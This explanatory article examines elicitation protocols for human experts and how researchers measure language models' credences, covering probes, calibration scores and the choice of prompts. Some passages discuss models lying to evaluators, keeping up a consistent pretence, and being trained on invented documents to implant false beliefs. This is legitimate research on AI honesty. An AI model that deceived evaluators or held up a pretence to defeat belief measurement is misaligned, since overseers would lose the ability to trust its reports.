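# Using structured elicitation protocols to measure what language models believe

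## What are elicitation protocols, and why try them on language models?

A false statement may be a mistake or a lie, and the wording rarely shows which. A doctor who wrongly tells a patient that a drug is safe is mistaken if she believes it and, roughly speaking, lying if she doesn't. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the speaker believed. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce false statements, so they raise the same problem. One possible tool is an elicitation protocol, a fixed procedure for drawing probability judgements from a respondent while limiting known biases. Statisticians, psychologists and risk analysts developed these protocols to interview human experts when a decision requires a number that no data can supply. The protocol produces a set of credences, which are degrees of belief in a claim expressed as numbers from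 0 to 1.

A language model writes an answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This is called sampling, and it means the same question can get different answers on different runs. The probabilities depend on the context, which is the text available to the model when it answers, including the prompt and any earlier turns of the conversation. They also depend on training. The model first learns to predict an enormous body of text. Post-training then shapes how it responds to people, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. So when a model writes "80% likely", those words may reflect the raters' preferences as well as the evidence on the question.

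### Why a plain question goes wrong

People give poor estimates when simply asked for a number. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, in which people start from a number already at hand and usually adjust too little. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, the statistician Tony O'Hagan (2019) reports a test of this on people attending his courses. He told them that 18.8 million people in England and Wales had given an answer other than "Christian" to the religion question in the 2011 census. He then asked for the probability that more than 8 million of these were Muslim, and the probability that more than 2 million were. The order of the two questions was random, and about 90 people saw each order. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both questions. The pattern held in all ten courses, apart from a single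 reversal in one of them.

Overconfidence has been documented for just as long. In studies where people gave ranges that they were 95% sure of, as few as 65% of the ranges contained the true value. O'Hagan cautions that researchers may pick quiz questions with surprising answers, which even sensible ranges would miss. But he also found signs of a deeper problem in a small experiment. He asked people to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow, and to give either a journey time that they were 95% confident of beating or one that they were "almost sure" of beating. The average answer was about 90 minutes whichever question came first, so people seem to pick a time they are "very likely" to beat without distinguishing between degrees of high confidence.

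Wording can also change people's answers when the facts stay the same, which is called a framing effect. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people how probable various reasons were for a car failing to start. One group saw seven categories of fault. Another saw the first three, with the other four combined as "all other problems", and gave those three higher probabilities than the first group did. When people answer as a group, junior members defer to senior ones, forceful speakers crowd out quiet ones, and the search for agreement can produce an overconfident consensus, which psychologists call groupthink.

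### SHELF

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) brings together a small group of experts and a facilitator skilled in interviewing. O'Hagan, one of its developers, recommends four to eight experts. Before the meeting, the organisers compile a dossier of evidence and the experts add to it. People judge an event more probable when examples come easily to mind, so the dossier keeps less memorable evidence in view. The experts then train on a practice question.

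Each expert privately writes down a lowest and a highest plausible value for the unknown quantity. Starting with the extremes counters overconfidence, because the expert has to consider the whole span of possibilities before settling on a best estimate. The facilitator then asks the experts to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside their range. An expert who would find the report credible should widen the range.

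After setting the lower and upper bounds, the expert gives a median, the value that the quantity is equally likely to be above or below. The expert then gives the quartiles, which split the range on each side of the median into two equally likely parts. The median and quartiles are quantiles, values below which a stated share of the probability lies. This order guards against anchoring because the interviewer hasn't suggested any numbers, and the two bounds pull the median in opposite directions.

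Some facilitators use chips instead. The expert spreads them over about ten bins, and putting three chips in one bin and one in another means the expert thinks the quantity is three times as likely to fall in the first. Experts find this easy, but O'Hagan advises against it, partly because people arrange the chips into pretty shapes and partly because they spread them too evenly across whatever bins they see. When he asked how many medals China would win at the next Olympics, one group gave an average probability of 0.077 to the category "less than 60". Another group saw that category split in two and gave the halves 0.104 in total. The sample was small, but the difference is in the same direction as in the car experiment.

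Next the facilitator reveals the private judgements and the experts argue about them, with encouragement for the quiet ones to speak. The experts must then agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing them all, even if they still disagree with each other. To catch groupthink, the facilitator compares this group judgement with the private ones, and challenges it if it is much more certain than the spread of opinions would justify and nothing in the discussion explains why. Software then fits a probability distribution to the agreed numbers and the experts inspect it. In a 2014 workshop on long-term illness among people over 85, the experts rejected the proposed curve because it didn't reflect how lopsided their judgement was.

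Each step has a rationale in psychology, but there is much less evidence that the whole procedure improves the numbers. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) asked three specialists in motor neurone disease ten seed questions, whose answers the interviewer knows and uses to score the respondent. The specialists answered alone, then again as a SHELF group. On two of three scoring methods, the group's distributions beat every individual and both of the mathematical averages tested. On the third, which uses only the distance between the median and the truth, an average weighted by past performance did better than the group. One specialist had given very different answers from the others on the four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people instead of percentages, and discussion helped by bringing the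 views closer together. However, the group also had the advantage of a second look at every question, and the trial included only three people. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, knew of no earlier attempt to measure SHELF's performance.

### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method reduces group pressure by keeping the experts apart. They answer anonymously, so nobody can defer to a senior colleague. A coordinator circulates a summary of everyone's answers, and the experts revise theirs over two or more rounds. A formula, often a plain average, then combines the final answers. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015), a review of the method's uses, lists reduced social pressure as a major strength over other group methods. Delphi's only protection against individual experts' biases is the design of its questions, so the European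 Food Safety Authority's version borrows SHELF's sequence, in which experts give a plausible range, then a median, then quartiles.

In the Authority's first attempt at this remote version, the experts received their training as written instructions by email, and according to O'Hagan, their answers showed that they had either not read the instructions or not understood them. Hanea and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that any particular arrangement of rounds and feedback gives more reliable results than another.

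IDEA, short for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate, is a two-round Delphi with a discussion between the rounds. Its distinctive feature is a four-step question. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation of Prior Information for Use in Acceptance Sampling* (Hicks, Colson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about the rate of faulty items after a production line moves to a new factory. The expert states the lowest plausible rate, the highest plausible rate and a best guess, and then says how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the range contains the true value. The bounds come before the best guess so that it can't act as an anchor. Asking for confidence also partly avoids the Heathrow problem, because the expert attaches a probability to a range they have already given instead of trying to find a range that matches "95%". It also makes the answers testable, since about seven of every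 ten ranges given with 70% confidence should contain the true value.

After the discussion, each expert answers again, still in private. The discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up misread questions, and groupthink is less likely because nobody has to reach agreement. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018) advise holding back background data until this stage, because experts may anchor on figures in it. SHELF's facilitators instead hand over the dossier at the start. Anchoring and forgetting the evidence are both real dangers, and no experiment has settled which is worse.

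IDEA's developers tested it in a forecasting tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence services began in 2011. Hemming and colleagues report that it helped to use diverse groups and let members see one another's estimates, and that the most valuable forecasters could be identified by their past performance on similar questions. Hanea and colleagues add that discussion usually improves the group's judgement, even though individuals stay close to their initial answers unless they hear a good reason to change them. They also say that, for the probability of a one-off event, the idea that asking for bounds improves the best guess remains an "insufficiently tested intuition". Much of this evidence comes from people who built the protocol, as it does for SHELF and Cooke's method, and nobody has compared the protocols in an experiment large enough to rank them.

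### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on nuclear safety, developed the classical model, in which experts never confer, to remove group pressure, and are judged by a test rather than their credentials. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the quantities of interest and for a set of seed questions. The seed questions measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events turn out true. The method detects an expert's overconfidence afterwards and gives that expert less weight, but doesn't prevent the overconfidence.

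The three quantiles cut the line into four intervals, which should catch the true values 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Suppose that an expert answers 20 seed questions. The true values ought to fall in the four intervals about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, and in fact they fall there 4, 6, 6 and 4 times. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the standard score. It starts from the relative information, which measures how far the observed shares s lie from the expected shares p:

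I(s, p) = the sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s / p)

| Interval | Expected share p | Observed share s | s × ln(s / p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.277 |
| 5% to 50% | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.122 |
| 50% to 95% | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.122 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.277 |

The terms add up to about 0.311, and multiplying by twice the number of questions gives 2 × 20 × 0.311 = 12.4. For a perfectly calibrated expert, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would get a value at least this large by chance, which here is about 0.006. Eight of the 20 true values fell outside the expert's ranges, when only two should have, so the expert is overconfident and gives ranges that are too narrow.

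The score depends heavily on the number of questions. The same shares over ten questions would give a p-value of about 0.10, which few people would count against an expert. The score also penalizes excessive caution only weakly. An expert whose ranges are so wide that all 20 true values land in the middle two intervals, ten in each, still scores about 0.24.

A separate information score is higher for narrower distributions. An expert's weight in the final average is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. Narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, note that information scores within a study typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. In one study they describe, nine experts on the Great Lakes answered 13 seed questions about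 fishing, wildlife watching and water use, and scored between 0.45 and about one in a billion. An equal-weight average of all nine scored 0.044, while the performance-weighted average, which used only two of the experts, scored 0.928.

That spread is not unusual. Across 33 studies, Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of 320 experts scored above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical rejection, and about a third scored below 0.0001. These were established specialists answering questions from their own fields. One remedy is to weight experts by their performance, which Hanea and colleagues conclude usually gives better calibrated and more informative averages than weighting them equally. O'Hagan points out that such comparisons use some seed questions to predict others and don't check predictions of the quantities the study was about.

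The choice of seed questions can also change the result. In the motor neurone disease trial, the specialist who did badly on the four per-100,000 questions received no weight. Williams and colleagues calculated that without those questions, the same specialist would have received the largest weight of the three. A less obvious problem is that seed questions often share a cause, such as one unusual year that affects several statistics, so a single surprise is counted many times. In simulations with related seed questions, Calleo found that the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%.

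### What the protocols assume

Colson and Cooke divide checking an expert's judgement into two parts: whether the judgement reflects what the expert believes, and whether the belief reflects reality. Seed questions test the second. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that nobody can measure the first, because elicitation is the only way to learn what the expert believes. That limitation is acceptable to a risk analyst, who only needs a good number, but not to someone trying to tell lies from mistakes. A respondent who knows the answers and states something else gets the same poor calibration score as one who has no idea.

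Elicitation protocols make three assumptions about the expert. The first is that the expert has fairly stable beliefs to report. The Heathrow exercise gives some reason to doubt this even of people, since its participants apparently had no settled 95% bound until someone asked for one. The second is that the expert is more or less willing to report those beliefs. SHELF's facilitators record conflicts of interest, but its steps are designed to reduce honest error, and a determined liar could get through all of them. The third is that the expert can't be made to forget a number or a colleague's opinion, so the protocols ask for bounds before best guesses and private answers before public ones.

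Language models differ from human respondents most obviously in memory. An evaluator can clear a model's context and ask the question again with no trace of the earlier exchange. O'Hagan needed two groups of about 90 people because nobody could answer both versions of the census question afresh, whereas one model can answer both versions thousands of times. Models can also answer many more seed questions. Hemming and colleagues advise asking people at most 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face interviewing, but Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements. It is hard to get that many from people at that pace, but a model can easily provide them.

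However, clearing a model's context does not remove what it learned in training. A seed question works only if the respondent does not already know the answer, and a model's training text may have included it. Colson and Cooke reject almanac questions even for human experts, because performance on them does not predict performance in the expert's own field. They suggest drawing questions from forthcoming reports and unpublished data instead. The case for using unpublished answers is even stronger with models.

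A model's willingness to give its best estimate is harder to take for granted than a human expert's. The expert has usually agreed to help and has a reputation to protect, while the model's willingness depends on what post-training rewarded and on what the context contains. Evaluators therefore distinguish a neutral prompt, which asks a question without any incentive to give a particular answer, from a pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to say something false. Paying people for accuracy under a suitable scoring rule can make honest reporting their best strategy, but it is unclear what would count as payment for a model.

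The assumption of stable beliefs is the weakest. When an expert's answers vary from day to day, an interviewer can reasonably treat the variation as noise around an opinion. A model's answers vary with sampling and with small changes in context, and it is not obvious that they reflect a single underlying opinion. Repeated sampling can measure the spread, but a narrow spread shows only that the answer is repeatable. To treat the answer as a belief report, meaning evidence of what the respondent believes, an evaluator needs some account of what a belief in a language model would be.

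## What would it mean for a language model to believe something?

The word "belief" can refer to three things in a language model. The first is the text it writes, such as "Paris is the capital of France". The second is a disposition, a stable tendency to answer and act as if the claim were true, however the subject comes up. The third is an internal state that represents the claim as true, some pattern in the numbers the model computes between reading a prompt and writing a reply. People who say that Paris is the capital of France usually also have the disposition and the internal state, so everyday talk about belief rarely needs to separate the three.

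A model's text, its dispositions and its internal state can differ on whether a claim is true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on tens of thousands of documents, many of them invented to suggest that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Afterwards the model used the cube law to solve physics problems, so its text expressed the false claim. But when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a passage that stated the cube law, it correctly identified the law as false, so its disposition depended on the task. They examined the internal state with a probe, a small separate program that learns to tell from a model's internal numbers whether a statement is true. The probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true, but did so much less reliably for the most blatant ones, including the cube law. An evaluator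 who saw only the physics answers would have concluded that the model believed the cube law, which the other two tests barely support.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes the opposite mismatch, in which models encode which of two things causes the other but fail to express it in their yes-or-no answers. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, look for a gap between a model's text and its dispositions by comparing the factor it says mattered most in a choice with the factor its choices suggest mattered most.

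### Keeling and Street's three claims

Researchers often write that a model is "75% confident" of something. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers mean this literally, that models may well have credences but nobody has shown it, and that the usual techniques may fail to measure those credences even if they exist.

The main argument for taking claims about a model's confidence literally is that the other readings fail. Someone who says that a model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* is making a claim about a film, not just giving the probability of the next word. They also mean more than that 75% is a useful number. A model could produce well-calibrated numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person, and researchers who want honest models worry about this. Their worry makes sense only if there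 is a real degree of confidence for the number to match.

This fits the honesty research that Keeling and Street quote, but other researchers are more cautious. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a satirical dialogue on a statistics blog, a speaker responds to audience criticism by switching to "belief-like representation", then "risk representations", then "pseudo-probability representations". The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed the term "quasi-belief" for discussing such states while leaving open whether they are real beliefs. But changing the word doesn't remove the evaluator's problem, because a model can lie only if what it says contradicts something in the model.

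Keeling and Street argue by inference to the best explanation that language models have credences. Some models can move through a simulated space by typing commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout. They may manage this because they have degrees of confidence about where things are, or because they exploit statistical patterns in how people write about space. Probes offer better evidence, since they predict whether a statement is true better than chance. But the state a probe detects might be something other than a belief, such as a desire that happens to line up with the truth, or it might lack the degrees that a credence needs.

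Newer work addresses the doubt about degrees of belief. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), researchers gave ordinary language models long sequences of symbols from 40 artificial processes, each with hidden states that affect which symbol comes next. An ideal observer would keep updating a probability for each hidden state. Simple probes recovered these probabilities from the models' internal activations. Where theory implied that the probabilities carry more information than a forecast of the next symbol, the probes found that extra information. So models can hold graded states of roughly the right kind. But these models had first read at least 15,000 symbols of the sequence, and a probability about an artificial process is very different from a credence about whether a drug is safe.

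The claim about measurement covers three techniques: asking the model to state its confidence as a number, asking the same question many times and counting the answers, and looking up the probability the model assigns to the word "Yes". Keeling and Street object to the first because the model samples its answer at random, so it states its true credence only by luck. This objection is weak, because a bathroom scale whose readings vary by a kilo still measures weight. They also accept that people's stated confidence probably varies in the same way.

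Counting many answers averages out the wobble, but the counts depend on settings that the evaluator chooses. The most important is the temperature, T, which controls how strongly the model favours its likeliest words. A word with raw score x has the probability

p = e^(x/T) / (the sum of e^(x/T) over all the words available)

If a model can answer only "Yes" or "No" and says "Yes" 75% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will say "Yes" 90% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 63% of the time at 2. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, with no cut-off for unlikely words. That suits a model trained only to predict text better than it suits a chatbot, because post-training shifts the probabilities towards whatever earns rewards. Keeling and Street also point out that nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match a credence. A person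 who is 60% sure it will rain and has to say yes or no will say yes every time, not six times in ten.

Looking up the probability of "Yes" has a different flaw: the model gives probabilities to words, whereas credences concern claims. The model could agree by writing "Sure", so the evaluator has to add up all the ways of agreeing. It could also write something irrelevant, so the evaluator divides by the total for agreeing and disagreeing:

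credence = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

Suppose a model gives 42% to agreement, 8% to disagreement and 40% to "probably". The formula yields 0.84, and it would yield the same if the 40% went to "unlikely" instead, although that model is plainly less sure. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend a formula of this form and deliberately leave out hedged answers so that they can check separately whether a model's hedges match its credence. But that check works only if the formula already gives the right credence. Keeling and Street add that rewording a question changes the probabilities, and they see no principled way to choose one wording over another.

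### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking inside the model. Paying a model to be accurate may not work, but researchers can read and edit every number inside it, which they can't do with a brain.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a model could form beliefs as a means of predicting text. In their view, sceptics who say a model can't believe anything because it only predicts text are confusing a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans came to keep track of the truth in the process. Experiments would have to show whether a model does the same, and Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards describe what to look for. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

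| Standard | What it requires | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state marks claims correctly where the model ought to know the answer | A probe sorts well-known facts correctly, including new kinds of sentence | The probe does no better than chance on new kinds of sentence |
| Coherence | The credences fit together across rewordings and logical combinations | "A is left of B" and "B is right of A" get the same credence | "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both get a high credence |
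| Uniformity | One way of reading the state works for every subject | A probe that learned from claims about cities also works for plants | Every subject needs its own probe |
| Use | The model relies on the state when it decides what to write | Editing the state from true to false changes the answers to match | Editing the state changes nothing |

A probe can score well without detecting truth. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann retested probes that had scored over 80% on sentences about common facts. None of those sentences contained negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that accompanied truth in the original sentences.

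Coherence doesn't show that a state is the model's own belief, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be coherent too. Incoherence is also hard to interpret. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) points out that the model may have no belief about the claim, or may have one that the probes missed.

The best evidence that an internal state functions as a belief is how the model uses it. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. Researchers could edit its internal state so that it treats "umbrellas keep people dry" as less likely to be true, then check whether it recommends something else. How the advice should change depends on what the model is trying to do, because a deceptive model needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest one does but will give different advice.

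In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four standards. Large models did well on accuracy, and coherence was moderate. Pushing the models' internal activations in the direction the probes had identified reliably changed their behavior, which supports use. Herrmann and Levinstein had reported weak evidence against uniformity, but Mendozza and Søgaard found that probes trained on varied data identified a direction that worked across subjects.

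### Truth as the aim of belief

A dictionary contains many true statements but has no beliefs. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) shows how even a model's new sentences could inherit their meaning from human authors, as a library's contents do. The paper then raises a difficulty for this view, since models seem able to refer to things that no human author has mentioned.

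Hofweber and colleagues distinguish believing information from merely carrying it by what an internal state is supposed to do. Beliefs are supposed to be true, so someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. On this view, a model that has only learned to predict text has no beliefs, even if it contains an accurate picture of the world, because a false picture would suit the model's purpose better if it improved prediction. Post-training can change this when raters reward true answers, because truth then becomes part of what the internal states are for, and they can count as beliefs.

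There is a mathematical argument that a system that aims at the truth also ought to be coherent. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. If we score each credence by its squared distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, the two scores add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not the claim is true. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would total 0.50 either way, so the incoherent pair is further from the truth whatever the facts are. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth in every case.

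The strongest reply is that raters reward what they think is true, so the model's real aim may be approval. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that people face a similar one, since they perceive only how things appear. The comparison doesn't fully answer the reply, because a person's comforting false belief is still defective as a belief, while a comforting falsehood that wins the rater's approval fully meets the training objective. The account is also not enough for an honesty test. Hofweber and colleagues say that their formula captures only "revealed belief", the belief that shows in a model's answers, and that it won't work for a model that has learned to lie.

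### Playing a character

In 2023, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and two co-authors set out the role-play view, which holds that a chatbot resembles an actor. Its statements reflect the character it is playing, not any belief of the model's own. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Shanahan co-wrote, reports signs of this inside Google's Gemma 3. The team used basic science questions to find a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates true answers from false ones. To make sure the direction wasn't just tracking what the model was about to say, they chose one that still worked when the prompt told the model to give the opposite answer to every question.

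After the model was given a ready-made conversation in which an AI explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god, the direction reversed for questions on those topics, and false answers landed on the "true" side. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the direction swung back and forth as the model switched roles. Science-fiction stories, including one about a conscious language model, had much less effect. The change seems to depend more on the role the model plays than on the subject matter.

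The same experiment provides the best reply to the role-play view. After the chakra conversation, the model's accuracy on chakra questions fell from 78% to zero, but its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%, and the internal separation between true and false answers to those general questions roughly held. Both characters seem to draw on the same general facts, so it is reasonable to call those facts the model's own beliefs. The role-play view is more convincing for what a model says about itself or about the topic the conversation has been developing. The experiment covered only a few conversations, but it shows that a probe fitted on short prompts can misread a model later in a long exchange.

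### Belief as the best prediction of behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that something has beliefs if people can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a roughly rational agent with beliefs. He didn't require any particular internal state. Wilder adds in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that the beliefs must also be ones a rational agent would form in the circumstances, because an observer can explain any behaviour by making up strange enough beliefs and desires.

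Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into an experiment. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields. The models had to judge whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including a plain probability, bets and decisions. They then tested whether a single number z for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16. Every yes-or-no decision had to follow the same simple rule:

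log-odds of saying yes = a + b × log-odds of z, with b greater than zero

Under the rule, a stronger belief can make "yes" more likely but never less likely. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This is the best evidence so far against Keeling and Street's doubts about simply asking for a number.

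They also looked at whether the belief belongs to the model or to a particular run. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning came before. On cases like these, a model has no single settled credence before it starts to reason.

A sceptic can accept all these predictions and still deny that the models believe anything, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. In practice, the method also can't expose a lie unless the model acts on the truth somewhere. A model that kept up the same pretence across all 16 questions would be as predictable as an honest one, and z would measure the pretence. On Dennett's account, a pretence that never slipped would be the model's belief.

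### A definition that can fail

Evaluators can't wait for philosophers to settle on one of these accounts, but they do need a definition of belief under which some models don't believe some of the claims they make. Otherwise every answer would count as a belief, so no answer could be a lie.

Under one workable definition, a model has a credence of about c in a claim, in a stated context, if it meets three conditions. Its answers to neutral prompts stay close to c when the wording changes. The same number predicts what the model does in tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it. Finally, its answers change little when someone challenges them without offering new evidence. The evaluator decides in advance how much deviation to allow.

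Slocum and colleagues' experiments show that conditions like these can separate cases that look alike at first. One of their false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether a model relied on it, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models trained on invented documents generally used the implanted facts in such tasks and defended them through four rounds of argument with another model. While reasoning at length about cakes, one model noted that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F. Models that had only read a persuasive prompt also used the false facts in these tasks but often dropped them when challenged, so they would fail the definition, as would the model with the cube law of gravity.

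Internal evidence is better used as a supporting check than as a fourth condition, at least for now. The standard probe classed most of the claims from the persuasive prompts as true, even though the models easily gave up many of them. If a model fails any of the three conditions, the evaluator should record that it has no clear belief about the claim. This matters for honesty tests such as MASK, which identify lies by comparing a model's statements with the beliefs the evaluator has elicited.

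## How is a probability distribution drawn from a model, and how accurate is it?

An evaluator can get a credence from a model in four main ways. The first two come from interviews with human experts, and involve asking the model for a probability in words or for quantiles or a histogram. The third is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. The fourth is to read the probabilities that the model computes for its next tokens, which are words or word fragments. These methods often give different numbers for the same question.

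### One question, four answers

A US health survey in 2017–2018 asked people whether they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. Suppose an evaluator wants a model's probability that more than 40% said yes. The model's answers in this table are invented to show how each method works.

| Method | What the evaluator does | What the model gives | Probability of "more than 40%" |
|---|---|---|---|
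| Words | Asks how likely it is that the figure is above 40% | "70%" | 0.70 |
| Quantiles | Asks for the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles | 32, 38, 41, 44 and 51 | 0.58 |
| Repeated sampling | Asks for a single best estimate 100 times, clearing the context each time | 42 in 90 runs, 39 in 10 runs | 0.90 |
| Token probabilities | Asks "Is it above 40%? Answer Yes or No" and reads the probabilities for the first word | Yes 0.60, No 0.15, other words 0.25 | 0.80 |

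The quantile figure is interpolated. The model puts a quarter of its probability between 38 and 41, and 40 is two-thirds of the way through that range. If the probability is spread evenly within the range, about 0.42 of the total lies below 40 and 0.58 above. A histogram makes this easier because the model assigns a probability directly to each bin, such as 30% to 40%. The token figure is 0.60 divided by 0.75, which leaves out the probability on other words. Hofweber and colleagues defend this formula.

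The numbers disagree because they measure different things. A stated probability is text the model generates, so it reflects the model's habits in writing numbers. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), earlier research found that models mostly state a confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and that asking for several guesses with a probability for each reduces the error. Quantiles are also generated text, but asking for them makes the model describe a whole range.

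Repeated sampling measures how often the model's preferred estimate falls above 40. A model could answer 42 every time and still be very uncertain. The share of answers above 40 also shifts with the temperature setting, although temperature doesn't change the model's information about smoking. Token probabilities read at a fixed temperature avoid this problem, but they describe how the model is likely to begin its reply. They can change when the answer options are "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No".

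### How much the choice of method matters

Sampling a model's answers repeatedly and asking it to state probabilities can produce very different distributions. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B where a traveller leaving Indianapolis would fly, with 300 US airports to choose from. When they asked for one destination at a temperature of 1, the model named Chicago O'Hare in 97% of 300 runs and Chicago Midway in the rest. At a temperature of 0.2, it named O'Hare every time. But when they asked it to write out a probability for every airport, a single reply covered about 35 of them, and the top five together received only about half of the probability. Using token probabilities instead was impractical because an airport code can take several tokens, and a full distribution would have needed 300 to 900 passes through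 the model.

Huang and colleagues interpret the model's single choice as its best guess and its written distribution as its beliefs about all the possibilities. The second interpretation is doubtful because the question is about how travellers behave. A model could be certain that travellers spread out over 35 airports, and the distribution would then describe the travellers rather than the model's uncertainty.

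Other comparisons that favour written distributions have the same problem. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that written distributions tend to match real human responses better than distributions built by simulating one person at a time. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used written distributions partly because token probabilities concentrate on far fewer answers than human opinion does. These findings are good evidence about which method best describes a population, but they don't show which best measures a model's confidence in a fact.

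For factual questions, the surrounding text can matter as much as the method. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) had five models answer questions from four collections and state their confidence in each answer. They then measured the same answer's token probability after different prompts, averaging over the tokens to avoid penalizing long answers. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Most of the change came from the instruction, probably because a chatbot given a bare question tends to start a full sentence, which makes a short answer unlikely as text even when its confidence in the answer is high.

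The prompt also changed which answers looked most certain. When Kim and Kang compared a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher token probability about 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% after the original prompt. Stated confidence was higher for the right answer 70% of the time, but it barely distinguished a correct answer from a plausible wrong one when the researchers supplied the answer. An evaluator who reports a model's token probability without the prompt leaves out most of what determines the number.

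### Ranges that miss the truth

When the answer is a quantity, researchers can test a model's ranges by counting how often they contain the truth. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for a best estimate and a 95% range on each of 400 questions about population statistics. The questions were drawn equally from personality tests in different countries, the US health survey, international health statistics and data on jobs. The team calculated the answers from raw data so that the models were unlikely to have seen the exact figures.

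The ranges contained the truth between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. Even the poor results in the older studies of people were around 65%, though those studies used different questions.

Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained 42.6% of the true values, and its typical error was about 23% of the true value. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 9.5% and about 90%. Longer reasoning widened the ranges on average but did not reliably improve the estimates or the share of true values the ranges contained. Moving from low to medium effort did cut GPT-5.2's typical error from 71% to 39%. Some other models appeared to do better at low effort, but they answered fewer and easier questions at that setting.

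Web search hurt accuracy more than it helped in a small trial with 25 questions from each source. Of the four models with reported results, Claude Sonnet 4.5's typical error more than doubled and Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 77%. Only GPT-5.2 seemed to improve, and its gain could have been due to chance. Hobor and colleagues suggest that search results interfere with a model's existing knowledge.

A statistical correction called conformal prediction worked much better. The team set aside 30% of the questions and, for each one, divided the model's error by the width of its range. From these ratios they chose a number, q, large enough to cover about 95% of them. They then replaced every remaining range with

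estimate ± q × original width

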